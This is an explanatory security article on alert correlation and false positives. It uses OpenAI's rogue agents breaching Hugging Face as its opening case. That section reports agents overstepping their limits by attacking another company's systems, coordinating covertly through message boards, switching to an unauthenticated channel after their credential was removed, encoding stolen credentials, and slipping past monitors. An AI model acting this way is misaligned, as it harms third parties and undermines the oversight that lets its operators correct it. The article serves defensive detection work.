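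OpenAI had three warnings before the agents reached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed them or failed to act on them, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

All three warnings involved Artifactory, where the agents left their messages, so the service name would have been a suitable key for joining them. The time window would have been harder to choose. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July were eight days apart, and the May observation came about a month before them, so a 24-hour window would have joined none of the three. The May observation may not have been in the log platform, since people made it and OpenAI mentions no alert.

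The account name would have been a poor key for linking events, because many of OpenAI's research workloads signed in to Artifactory with one shared credential, and an entry under that name could have come from any of them. OpenAI removed the credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July. The agents then set up a second message board through a part of the service that required no login, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which Willison (2026) compiled from a talk by OpenAI. Those requests would have had no account name to join on.

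Some of the missing connections were between people. According to OpenAI's report, the responders on 27 June identified the message board, but the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about it, or did not grasp its significance, on 5 and 6 July. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and by the next day the agents were online and exchanging messages again. Muncaster (2026), in the Infosecurity Magazine article *OpenAI*, describes the whole response team as unaware of the board, which is hard to reconcile with the 27 June investigation. A correlated alert might have shown the June finding to the people responding in July, if somebody had recorded it in the first alert.

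OpenAI's report mentions no alert between 5 July and 19 July, a period that covers the entire attack on Hugging Face. The alert on 19 July was for a different attack, by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI's monitoring led it to the Hugging Face intrusion only through this later attack, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. Vectra AI, which sells detection products, gives OpenAI too much credit when it writes that both teams caught the activity independently.

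### What Hugging Face's monitoring noticed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system in which a language model sorts through security data, and says that correlating signals exposed the intrusion. The company's later timeline is more critical, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. It reports that several monitoring tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their severity enough, and the signals were not linked while the attack was under way.

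Both accounts can be true if the signals were linked only late in the attack. By the last recovered action, the agents had been able to read internal data for more than 57 hours. Most of that time fell on a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. This suggests a faster human response might have mattered as much as better correlation, although the company doesn't say how long any alert waited.

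Vectra AI uses the first account to argue that single anomalies were noise and that correlating them revealed the intrusion. The evidence for this is thin, because Hugging Face hasn't published how many other correlated alerts its system raised that month or how many were false. The case shows that correlation can find a real intrusion, but not whether it removes false positives.

Elastic later matched each stage of the intrusion to detection rules it already offered. A team can use that mapping to check its coverage, but Hugging Face already had signals, so more single-stage rules alone would not have solved its problem.

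### Reconstructing the attack from several logs

After the attack, Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, dated from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, and grouped them into roughly 6,280 clusters. Many of the actions come from logs the agents left on an outside code-running service, according to Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), as quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

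Hugging Face's own logs could not have been enough, because much of the early activity was on other companies' systems. Of the 17,613 actions in Hugging Face's replay of the attack, noze counts 3,779 on 9 July and 1,135 on 10 July, so about 28% took place before the agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face. Another security company had more evidence. *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article in SC Media, describes 544 files and other objects that the company's monitoring had catalogued from two public repositories the agents used for storage. They were uploaded over less than nine hours on 11 and 12 July.

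Addresses, sessions and agent identities are usual keys for joining events, but they would have worked badly on this record. The agents worked from many short-lived sandboxes and passed commands through public websites, so addresses and sessions kept changing. Muncaster cites a review by the research group METR, according to which more than 700 agents took part, so a rule that grouped events by agent would have split the attack into hundreds of groups. The agents had also encoded the credentials they stole. According to noze, a plain text search of the logs found only a quarter of these credentials, and Hugging Face found the rest after it worked out how to decode the data.

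Many rules would have discarded much of the evidence before linking any events. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed, and a rule that keeps only successful events would have dropped those. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that the agent marked every destructive request to the cloud provider as a dry run, which simulates a change without making it. A rule that alerts on deleted data would not have fired. The number of failed or simulated requests could be a good signal in such a case, though a developer testing a new script also produces them.

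Hugging Face used language models to work through the log, which it says took hours instead of the usual days. The analysts were reconstructing an attack they already knew had happened, which is much easier than spotting one among ordinary traffic.

### How the companies found the connection

On 20 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face compared their findings. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials in a storage account that the agents used on another company's platform. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because the intruder had taken them. In its own investigation, it had also found the same storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory service.

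These were excellent joining keys, because two unrelated incidents are unlikely to share the same stolen credentials. But each company held only one side of the match, and no detection rule could run across both sets of logs. The companies found the connection only because OpenAI asked for help with the credentials. If Hugging Face had published the hostname on 16 July, OpenAI could have searched for it and perhaps recognised it at once. Neither company has said when Hugging Face found the hostname, so Hugging Face may not have had it by then.

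A Reuters account, which ran as Republic World's *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*, came out before either technical report and differs from OpenAI's in three respects:

- Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and three other people told Reuters that the companies first communicated about the hack on or around 20 July. OpenAI dates its first contact to 17 July, and Willison's timeline places it on 16 July. Wolf may not have counted, or known of, a customer's routine inquiry.
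- Reuters could not establish why OpenAI staff searched their logs on the weekend of 18 and 19 July. OpenAI's report attributes the investigation to the alert on 19 July.
- One person told Reuters that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. OpenAI's report doesn't describe such a case.

OpenAI told Reuters that the story contained several inaccuracies but did not say what they were. The accounts agree that OpenAI recognised its own agents' role only after Hugging Face had stopped the attack and made it public. No outsider has checked how OpenAI handled its alerts. Redwood Research reviewed the incident with METR, but it focused mostly on 7 to 13 July and left OpenAI's investigation process out of its scope.

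OpenAI has since begun to collect the same basic records on identities, networks and administrative changes across its research environments, which should make it easier to link events from different parts of the company. It is also extending its monitoring of the models' written reasoning to more training and testing. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

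OpenAI says the monitor it now uses would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may well be right, but OpenAI made the assessment knowing what the agents had done, and it hasn't said how often the monitor pages staff about harmless activity. Most companies couldn't use this method on a third-party assistant because they can't see the model's reasoning and must rely on each service's logs.

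## Why most of the alerts are false

Few companies publish the share of their alerts that turn out to be false. In most of the available counts, alerts on real attacks are a small minority. The size of that minority varies, partly because security teams use "false positive" for three different things: misread events, authorised activity and unsafe use.

### Three kinds of false positive

Some alerts are false because a rule matches something its author didn't mean to find. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) includes an analyst's account of a customer who sold a product called a drop table, probably a fold-down side table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, so every sale triggered an alert for a database attack. AI agents cause similar false alerts. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) describes a coding agent that looked for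 a free network port on the developer's laptop and then started a Python script. This triggered an alert for a possible reverse shell, a connection that lets an outsider control the computer.

Some alerts correctly detect activity that the company has authorised. For example, a rule that looks for outdated versions of Java will fire on an old system that the company has decided to keep. Alahmadi and colleagues call this a benign trigger. Analysts often can't identify one from the log alone. Red Canary, a security company, has published log records of a user's consent to ChatGPT in Microsoft Entra. They contain the application's name and the result, "success", but the analyst has to check elsewhere whether company policy allows ChatGPT at work.

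Unsafe use exposes the company even without an attacker. In one of Fishbein's examples, an agent on a Mac needed stored credentials and copied the entire keychain, the system's store of passwords and keys, into a temporary file. The resulting alert was a true positive if that means an alert on activity that needed a response, because somebody should delete the file and stop the agent from copying the keychain again. A team that counts only attacks as true positives would record the alert as false. Sophos argues in *When AI agents look like attackers* that some rules should keep firing on agents for this reason.

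Whether an alert counts as false therefore depends on which question the team asks:

| Subject of the alert | Did the rule match what its author intended? | Did the activity need a response? | Was an attacker involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread event | No | No | No |
| Authorised activity | Yes | No | No |
| Unsafe use | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attack | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The labels in a SOC's own software may not match these categories. When an analyst closes an incident in Sentinel, Microsoft requires one of five classifications: true positive, benign positive ("suspicious but expected"), false positive because of incorrect logic, false positive because of incorrect data, and undetermined. None of them describes unsafe use. One analyst might close the keychain alert as a true positive and another might close the next one as a benign positive, which would make the rule's precision unreliable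 when calculated from these labels.

### How the definition changes the measured rate

*AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes a model trained to classify incidents, which are groups of related alerts. The training data came from incidents that analysts at Microsoft's customers had already graded. On average across 12 regions, the analysts had marked 19% as true positives, 35% as false positives and 46% as benign positives. If benign positives count as false too, the false share rises from 35% to 81%.

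The share of incidents marked "false positive" ranged from 17% to 52% across regions, but the combined share of false and benign positives ranged only from 71% to 87%. Analysts in different regions seem to agree fairly well on how many incidents are harmless, but much less on which of the two labels to use. Freitas and Gharib say that "benign positive" has no standard definition and that its use varies even within a single SOC.

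These percentages cover only some of the incidents the SOCs received, because analysts don't grade every incident and Freitas and Gharib kept at most 1,000 examples of each combination of detectors and grade. That limit removes the most repetitive incidents, which are probably harmless more often than the rest, so the true share of false alerts may be higher.

Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, had a complete set of alerts from one tool. They sorted 14.4 million network alerts that a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois recorded between December 2020 and July 2022:

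| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | 3,948,645 | 27.37% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.91% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% |

The share of false alerts depends on whether failed attacks count as real cases. Most of these were outsiders scanning the network for a way in. If failed attacks count, between 49% and 73% of the alerts were false, depending on what caused the unexplained ones. If only successful attacks count, at least 76% were false, and possibly as many as 99.99%.

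The figures also depend on whether one counts alerts, attacks or targets. The 1,114 alerts on successful attacks came from only three attacks, and a single compromised database server accounted for 1,101 of them, mostly because the intruder used it to try to log in to other computers. The monitoring tool also summarized scans, so an attacker who probed 200 computers might produce one alert. When Yang and colleagues used connection records to expand these summaries into one alert per target, the 14.4 million alerts became 49.5 million.

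Of the 20 practitioners whom Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives. In separate interviews with 21 people at seven SOCs, one lead analyst put the share of false positives at 99%. That figure is one person's impression, and the researchers did not count any alerts themselves. They concluded that most of the false positives were benign triggers, meaning alerts on authorised activity that looks suspicious, so the figure reflects such activity more than faulty rules.

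The interviews also suggest why analysts end up investigating authorised activity. One SOC saw a flood of unusual network traffic that the networking team couldn't explain. It came from a new security tool that somebody had installed without telling the SOC. A sales department could easily cause the same confusion by connecting an AI agent to the customer database without telling anyone. Another interviewee said that analysts who work for outside customers tend to raise a lot of alarms as a precaution.

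### Why accurate rules produce mostly false positives

Even a very accurate rule will produce mostly false positives if attacks are rare enough. The numbers in this example are invented:

- A company's AI agents run 1,000,000 sessions a day.
- Ten of those sessions are malicious.
- A rule fires on 99% of malicious sessions.
- The rule also fires on 0.1% of harmless sessions. This is its misfire rate.

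The rule catches an average of 9.9 malicious sessions a day. It also fires on about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones, so only about one alert in 100 is for a malicious session.

Bayes' theorem gives the general form of this calculation. Let M mean that a session is malicious and A that it raises an alert. The rule's precision is P(M | A), the probability that a session is malicious given that it raised an alert:

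P(M | A) = P(A | M) × P(M) / [P(A | M) × P(M) + P(A | not M) × P(not M)]

= 0.99 × 0.00001 / [0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999]

≈ 0.0098, or just under 1%.

P(M) is the base rate, here one session in 100,000. The second term in the brackets, for false positives, is about 100 times larger than the first, so a better detection rate barely improves precision. A rule that caught every malicious session would add one true alert every ten days, and its precision would still be about 1%.

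For a precision of one half, the two terms in the brackets must be equal:

P(A | not M) = 0.99 × 0.00001 / 0.99999 ≈ 0.0000099.

That is a misfire rate of about 1 in 100,000, a hundred times lower than the rule in the example. Here is the same calculation for other misfire rates, with a second rule that catches only 70% of malicious sessions:

| Misfire rate | False positives a day | Precision if the rule catches 99% | Precision if it catches 70% |
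|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9.0% | 6.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 49.7% | 41.2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 90.8% | 87.5% |

The weaker rule misses about three more attacks a day, which may be a serious loss, but at the same misfire rate its alerts are nearly as likely to point to real attacks.

Odds make it easier to judge a single signal. Before any alert, the odds that a session is malicious are about 1 to 100,000. The example rule is 990 times more likely to fire on a malicious session than on a harmless one (0.99 divided by 0.001), so an alert raises the odds to about 1 to 101. To reach even odds, an alert would have to be about 100,000 times more likely in a malicious session than in a harmless one. A common client name such as python-requests, which appeared in the Drift thefts, barely changes the odds. The ratios for several signals can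 be multiplied together, but only if the signals are independent among malicious sessions and among harmless ones, and new AI assistants often break that condition.

Axelsson applied this reasoning to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). His example was a small network that produced 1,000,000 log records a day and suffered two intrusions, each affecting ten records. With a misfire rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector that caught every intrusion would have a precision of 66%, and one that caught 70% of them would have a precision of 58%. With a misfire rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of the alarms would be real. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness more than missed intrusions do.

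Axelsson also doubted that people would tolerate a device that was wrong half the time. He had to rely on studies of power stations, mills and ships, because nobody had run such experiments in computer security. The later interviews suggest that analysts are more patient than he feared, since the one who put false positives at 99% added that the team still had to look at them. But in 2013, a malware detector at the US retailer Target raised an alarm about the software that thieves were using to steal card data, and nobody acted on it after the company's SOC in Bangalore passed it to Minneapolis. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the staff may have been sceptical of the tool's alarms, though there are other possible explanations.

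The calculation is simple, but a team can easily put the wrong numbers into it. One common mistake is to mix up units. Suppose that each agent session contains 50 requests and a rule misfires on 0.1% of harmless requests. If the misfires are independent, the chance that a harmless session contains at least one is

1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 4.9%.

The SOC would then receive alerts on about 49,000 harmless sessions a day instead of 1,000. Even if the rule caught all ten malicious sessions, its precision would be about 0.02%. A misfire rate of 0.1% is therefore hard to interpret unless the vendor says whether it is per request, per session or per day.

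The term "false positive rate" can also mislead, because it has two meanings. In statistics, it is the share of harmless events that raise an alert, which is 0.1% in the original example. Security companies often use it to mean the share of alerts that are false, which is 99% in the same example.

The base rate is the hardest number to obtain. Ten malicious sessions a day would be alarming for most companies. If there were only one every ten days and nothing else changed, the rule would raise about 10,000 false positives for each true alert. In practice, one harmless program can trigger the same rule repeatedly, so false positives do not occur at random, although the formula might suggest they do.

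### Intezer's count of AI-related alerts

Fishbein's study, published in August 2026, is a rare large count of alerts connected with AI. Her employer, the security company Intezer, runs a platform that investigates alerts automatically. Of roughly 16.9 million alerts from its customers, about 73,000, or 0.43%, involved AI in some way. She sorted them into three classes, and the approximate counts follow from her percentages:

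| Class | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Noise: legitimate activity | 94.1% | 68,700 |
| Unsafe use: exposure without an attack | 5.8% | 4,200 |
| Real attacks: confirmed compromises or attackers' operations | 0.02% | 15 |

Precision again depends on what counts as a correct alert. About one alert in 5,000 was correct if only attacks count, and about one in 17 if unsafe use also counts.

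Even the 15 attacks may overstate the danger from companies' own agents. They were phishing emails that used AI brands as bait, such as a false invitation to an OpenAI partner event, and a rule for detecting AI-mediated activity would not be expected to fire on them. Fishbein found no compromise caused by an organisation's own agent, despite thousands of alerts about such agents' activity.

The boundary between noise and unsafe use is less clear. The main risk Fishbein describes is developers running coding agents with permission prompts turned off, yet she also names those sessions as the largest single source of false positives. One of her examples of an apparent attack is a coding tool that copied the memory of a running process, a known way to steal passwords. The tool was probably trying to fix a fault, but its action still looks like unsafe use. Classifying such cases slightly differently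 could change the 5.8% considerably, though the 94.1% would still be a large majority.

The false alerts were concentrated in particular rules. For all but one of the noisiest rules, between 77% and 99% of the AI-related alerts were benign. The exception, at 37% benign, was a rule for ClickFix, a trick in which a web page persuades someone to copy and run a harmful command. This rule often fired on agents running without permission checks, so its lower share of benign alerts reflects unsafe use more than successful attacks.

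A single detection at one customer produced 55% of all the "critical" verdicts. It flagged Expand.exe, a Windows program that unpacks compressed files, as a sign that an intruder was moving tools between computers. The activity came from a developer's coding agent setting up its working environment. Fishbein doesn't give the number of critical verdicts, but a manager who saw only the total could have thought the danger was more than twice as great as the other detections suggested. A share pooled from many customers is also a poor forecast for any one of them, because a company without that program and that agent would have had a very different list of critical alerts.

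Fishbein reports that AI-related alerts grew by 685%, or almost eightfold, between February and June 2026. She gives the same percentage for the growth in their share of all alerts, but both figures can be right only if the total barely changed. In her conclusion, she mentions 18-fold growth in six months without reconciling it with the 685%. Intezer also added customers during the study, which would increase the number of alerts even if nothing changed at a typical company. Rapid growth is believable, given how quickly companies have adopted coding agents, but neither figure is reliable enough for planning a team's staffing.

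It is also unclear whether AI-related alerts are worse than others, because Fishbein gives no breakdown for the other 99.57%. About one alert in 13,000 at the supercomputing centre belonged to a successful attack, so one in 5,000 doesn't look unusually bad, although the centre had a different kind of network and defined an attack differently.

A count of investigated cases can give a very different impression from a count of alerts. For Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware*, researchers reviewed 86 cases from July 2025 to June 2026 that carried an AI tag:

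| What the case involved | Cases |
|---|---|
| Genuine attack involving AI | 34 |
| Harmless developer tools | 25 |
| An AI keyword that appeared by chance | 27 |

Attacks make up 40% of these cases, compared with 0.02% of Intezer's alerts. A managed security service opens a case only after filtering out most of the noise, which probably explains much of the difference. The 27 keyword matches aren't necessarily false positives, since a case that mentions AI by chance may still be an attack of another kind. Nearly all of the 34 attacks involved fake AI websites or software, which fits Intezer's finding that attackers mostly exploit the popularity of AI brands.

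Both companies sell services that such findings help promote, and both classified their own customers' activity, so neither company's figures come from a neutral sample. Intezer didn't publish the number of companies in its study or any test of whether a second analyst would assign the same labels. Its study also starts from alerts, so it can't show how many attacks didn't raise one.

The supercomputing centre's records suggest that this gap can be large. Yang and colleagues compared its network alerts with 11 successful attacks the centre investigated between 2018 and 2022. The alerts missed four of them. In all four, the attacker had taken over an existing user's account, and the centre learned of the attack from users or by other means. An attacker who steals an agent's OAuth token also uses legitimate access. If he triggers no alert, his activity isn't counted in Intezer's percentages,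 however much he takes.

### Coding agents and OAuth grants

Most of the alerts in Intezer's study came from coding agents on developers' computers. These agents start shells, read stored credentials, download packages and open network connections, much as an intruder does after breaking into a laptop. Many of the rules that security companies wrote to catch this behaviour predate AI agents and assign it a high severity. An agent may also run hundreds of commands in a day, and each one can trigger a false alert.

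An OAuth grant leaves a much smaller trace, usually a single consent event in Google's or Microsoft's log. Software that monitors processes on the employee's laptop detects only a running browser. When she pastes a confidential document into a chatbot, the browser sends the text over an ordinary encrypted connection. Some companies collect logs of these events but have no rule that raises an alert on them. Where a rule exists, its severity may be low, as with Palo Alto Networks' consent alert.

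Fishbein found alerts on consents to ChatGPT at several customers and a cluster of data-protection alerts about uploads at one. She says most were benign but gives no percentage. She also argues that data leaves the company through this quieter activity, so a small number of alerts is weak evidence that little is happening.

The 94.1% average is therefore a poor estimate of how often an OAuth rule is wrong. Suppose that 2% of the 73,000 alerts, about 1,460, concerned OAuth grants (an invented share, because Fishbein doesn't publish one). The average could be 94.1% whether all of those alerts were noise or none were, because the noise share among the remaining alerts would only have to be 94.0% in the first case and 96.0% in the second.

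A rule for OAuth applications can be very precise when it looks for something that attackers use and hardly anyone else does. Huntress' *Never Just One Termite* (2025) describes alerts on five legitimate Microsoft 365 applications that attackers favour. The alerts' false-positive rate averaged 1.8% over about 1,500 reports. This is a share of alerts, so about 27 of the reports were false if that rate holds across all of them. Huntress surveyed more than 8,000 organisations and found at least one of the five applications in about 10% of them.

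That precision depends on how few employees use the five applications for ordinary work. If a vendor relaunched one of them as a popular AI assistant and another 3,000 employees connected it, a rule that matched the application's name would raise 3,000 more false alerts. Its precision would fall from about 98% to about 33%, although it would still catch the same attacks.

A list of names can't be used to find an application that an attacker has made for one victim. To find such applications, Huntress searched for ones that fewer than 1% of its customers had, that only one user had connected and that held powerful permissions. It found more than 500 malicious applications, some of them years old. Huntress reports that adding permissions to the search raised the hit rate significantly, but doesn't say how many harmless applications analysts had to examine. A new AI product that one employee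 is trying out would meet all three conditions.

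## Tuning and testing a rule

When most of a rule's alerts are false, the team can tune the rule so that harmless activity triggers it less often. Take the example rule that fires when an AI tool makes more than 300 requests to Drive within ten minutes. It will often fire because an employee has asked her assistant to summarise a large archive. The team could quiet it in five ways (the numbers are again invented):

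| Method | Change to the example rule | What the team loses |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold | Fire above 1,000 requests | Alerts on thefts that take 301 to 1,000 requests |
| Narrow the condition | Count only files marked confidential | Alerts on everything else, including confidential files that nobody marked |
| Add context | Fire above 1,000 requests for agents in an inventory of approved agents, and above 300 for all others | Alerts on medium-sized thefts with an approved agent's token |
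| Lower the severity | Change medium to low | No alerts, but analysts may reach them late or never |
| Write an exception | Ignore the legal department's document-review tool | Every alert on that tool, whoever is using its token |

Teams often choose the exception. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) explains why the alternatives are less attractive. A SOC can rarely order another department to stop the harmless activity. Writing a more precise condition takes work, and may be impossible if nothing in the log distinguishes the harmless case from the harmful one. Lowering the severity doesn't reduce the number of alerts. An exception takes little work and leaves the rest of the rule in place.

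Context can reduce false positives without silencing anything, if it is relevant to the rule. Canale withheld reference tables from the detectors in his simulated company. Without the device inventory, a system that combined weak signals raised 51 false positives a day instead of 31, because it could no longer link a laptop and an account to the same person. Without the on-call schedule, his tuned rules raised 76 instead of 67. Withholding the register of software builds made no difference. His tables were complete, which is rare for an inventory of AI agents.

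In the same simulation, Canale's correlation rules at first produced 4,310 false positives a day. He then switched off each rule for the people, devices and services whose harmless activity had triggered it during a 12-hour learning period. These exceptions cut false positives to 62 a day but also lowered recall from 0.69 to 0.60, so the rules missed about one in eight of the attacks they had caught before. That is a worthwhile trade-off, but harmless activity was already labelled in the simulation. A real team has to judge for itself what is harmless, and could write an exception for an intruder who is already in its systems.

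### Writing a narrow exception

The broadest exception for the legal department's tool takes one line:

```
ignore if event.application = "Document Review"
```

A narrower one limits the client, the users, the data, the volume and the time:

```
ignore if all of these are true:
    event.client_id = the tool's client ID
    event.user      is in LEGAL_REVIEWERS
    event.file      is in the folder "Contracts for review"
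    files read today by this user and client  <= 2,000
    today           is before 1 March 2027

owner:   head of legal operations
reason:  review of new contracts
```

The client ID keeps the exception from covering a lookalike app with the same name. The SOC asks the owner before it renews the exception. The folder condition takes the most work, because the team would have to run the rule on the Drive log instead of the OAuth log and keep a list of what the folder contains.

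Suppose a thief steals a token that the tool holds for one of the reviewers:

| What the thief does | Broad exception | Narrow exception |
|---|---|---|
| Copies 5,000 contracts from the folder in an hour | No alert | Alert soon after the 2,000th file |
| Copies 1,500 contracts from the folder | No alert | No alert |
| Copies 400 payroll files in ten minutes | No alert | Alert |
| Copies 200 payroll files in ten minutes | No alert | No alert, because 200 is below the rule's own threshold |
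| Copies 400 contracts in ten minutes after 1 March | No alert | Alert, unless somebody has renewed the exception |

The narrow exception still misses a theft that looks like the tool's daily work. If the vendor publishes its network addresses, the team could add a sixth condition requiring activity to come from one of them. The theft of 1,500 contracts would then raise an alert if the thief worked from his own computer, but not if he broke into the vendor's cloud and worked from there.

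### Why exceptions outlast their reasons

Exceptions have an expiry date because people rarely remove them. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined 8,234 changes to the logic of SigmaHQ's public rules over nine years. They found 1,642 changes that added exceptions and 304 that removed them, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. They estimate that 86.7% of exceptions are still in force after three years. A program classified the changes, and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand. About 83% of the sampled additions were real, so the exact counts are less certain than the general pattern.

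An old exception can still be correct. However, exceptions lasted just as long on rules that were the only coverage for an attack technique as on rules backed up by others, so nobody seems to prioritize reviewing the riskier ones. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest this is because analysts usually review a rule after it fires, and an exception stops the rule from firing on the activity that somebody would need to reconsider.

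One rule in the collection watches for programs that load a Windows component used to manage backup copies, as ransomware often does before it encrypts files. In October 2022 a maintainer exempted every program in the "Program Files" folders and left a comment asking users to exempt only their specific backup products instead. The broad exemption was still there three and a half years later, and any company that copies the rule unchanged copies the exemption too.

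Many exceptions are also easy to exploit. Of those based on a file's location or name, 64.1% would apply to any program that an ordinary user saved under the right name. The application name in the broad exception above has the same weakness. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran recommend starting a review with exceptions that are both broad and open to anyone, which were 12.3% of those based on files. Another 18.4% named one specific file in a protected folder, and a team can reasonably leave those alone. Before accepting an exception, a team can check the rule's text to see how broad the exception is and whether it is open to anyone.

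SigmaHQ's maintainers write for many companies at once, and a single SOC may behave differently. It may well have less time for reviews.

### Which rules should keep firing

Some rules should have no exception for AI agents. Sophos published a week of data from June 2026 on the rules that coding agents had triggered on its customers' Windows computers. Among blocking rules, which stop an action as well as recording it, those that detect attempts to obtain passwords and keys (credential access) made up 56.2% of the hits downstream of AI agents. Those that detect suspicious ways of running code (execution) made up 28.8%. Sophos counted unique machines, so repeated hits on one computer didn't inflate the figures.

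This mix partly reflects which rules Sophos allows to block activity. Among its silent rules, which only record a match, the largest groups were evasion (38.5%) and communication with an outside controller (34.0%). Credential access was below 10%. Sophos gives no totals, so the percentages don't show how often agents trigger rules or how many of the hits were false. The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Found Triggering Endpoint Security Rules Built to Catch Attackers* (2026) also notes that the data cover one vendor's customers, not the whole industry.

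The individual cases are more useful for tuning:

| What the agent did | Why it matters | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote commands in a format that attackers once used as a disguise | The format does no harm by itself | Tune the rule |
| Decrypted passwords stored in the browser, probably to automate a web session | The agent can now use the employee's accounts | Keep firing |
| Listed the credentials that Windows had stored | Anyone who controls the agent learns which accounts to target | Keep firing |
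| Tried to download a genuine Python installer with one Windows utility, then with another after Sophos blocked it | The same method can fetch malicious programs | Keep firing |
| Tried to add a script that would run at every start-up | Sophos couldn't tell what the script was for | Keep firing |

A reasonable test for a rule is whether the SOC would want an alert if a person had done the same thing by hand. It wouldn't need one for a developer's oddly formatted command. Sophos wrote a rule to catch disguised commands more than five years ago, and has already adjusted it because agents write similar ones. A program that decrypts passwords saved in a browser is worth an alert whoever started it. Sophos considers the browser case almost certainly harmless but still says the alert was justified.

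The team can reduce alerts from such rules by changing what the agent does. It could give the agent a browser profile with no saved passwords, or an approved way to install Python. Fishbein suggests running AI tools in a container or virtual machine, which limits what they can reach and makes their actions easier to distinguish from the user's. An exception that applies only inside that container or virtual machine is then much safer than one that applies wherever the agent runs.

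### Agents that run without permission prompts

Coding agents normally ask before they run a command or change a file. Many have an option, or "flag", that turns off these permission prompts, and developers use it to save time. Fishbein named sessions run with this flag as both the main exposure and the largest source of false positives. Every one she examined was legitimate development work, but she also points to a published attack in which malicious code ran freely because somebody had started a coding agent with its permission prompts disabled.

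This makes an exception hard to write. Exempting agents that run without prompts removes the noise but also hides the exposure. Without an exemption, alerts on developers who use the flag every day can fill the queue.

Elastic's *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass* is a published rule that detects these flags in five coding tools. It has medium severity and raises one alert each time a matching process starts. If 40 developers each started 25 such sessions a day, it would raise 1,000 daily alerts. Elastic suggests exceptions for particular machines or groups of users, and gives approved sandboxes with no outbound network access as a harmless case. A developer's ordinary laptop isn't such a case, because an agent there can reach both the internet and the developer's saved credentials. The rule checks only the command that starts the agent, so it would miss an agent that took the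 same setting from a configuration file.

A team could alert on the flag separately from what the agent does afterwards. One rule would report the flag once a month for each user and machine, or 40 alerts a month in this example. Somebody would then decide whether the developer may work that way. The rules for stolen passwords and new start-up programs would keep their severity, and their alerts would show whether the agent was running without prompts.

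Elastic describes a case from July 2026 that supports this approach. On a developer's Mac, a Claude Code session with prompts disabled sent a login and password to an address on a free tunnelling service. It then opened a tunnel that made a program on the laptop reachable from the internet, and installed start-up items to keep the tunnel open. Elastic could not tell from the records whether the developer was managing his own dashboard remotely or something more serious was happening. An exception for everything Claude Code starts would have hidden the whole session.

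Elastic advises against closing such alerts just because a trusted agent started the process. A separate, noisier rule records every program that an AI tool starts, including routine commands. Elastic treats these matches as background for other alerts, so that an analyst can see what else the agent was doing at the time.

### Testing before a rule goes live

Every change to a rule can introduce a mistake, so the team should test the new version before relying on it. The tests below answer different questions:

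| Test | Question |
|---|---|
| Replay old logs | How often would the rule have fired on ordinary work? |
| Inject a known bad sequence | Does it fire on the attack it is meant to catch? |
| Run a benign twin | Does it also fire on harmless work of the same shape? |
| Run silently on live logs | How many alerts will the SOC receive now? |
| Repeat after a change | Does it still work? |

To replay a rule, the team runs it over stored logs, perhaps from the last 90 days, and counts the matches. The replay should deliver events with their original delays, as Canale's simulation did. Otherwise the rule will use records that would not yet have reached a live rule. The team should also choose the threshold on one period and measure the results on another. Canale set thresholds on three simulated periods, with a limit of ten false positives a day, then tested them on seven new ones. Each of his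 better systems exceeded the limit in two to four of the seven.

**Known bad sequences.** Old logs may contain no attack, so the team has to supply one. To test for a theft like the one from Cloudflare, the team could use a test application with its own client ID to list record types, count some dummy records and export them. It should try a version that takes three minutes and one that takes five days. Someone other than the rule's author should write at least a few of the tests, since the author will tend to test what she already had in mind.

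A test can also be circular. *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (2026) describes software that writes detection rules from simulated attacks. To check that a rule fires, the software builds a log line from the rule's own first keyword. According to the paper, a 100% success rate on such lines shows only that the matching works.

Its test on harmless lines is more informative, because those lines don't come from the rules. The rules for web traffic fired on four of 800 checks, all because two rules didn't distinguish a common address from a suspicious one that differed only in a capital letter. The seven rules for chatbot prompts fired on none of 700 checks, but each rule was tested on only 100 prompts. If a rule doesn't fire on any of 100 independent harmless prompts, its true false positive rate could be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence). At a company with 10,000 prompts a day,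 that would be about 300 false positives a day.

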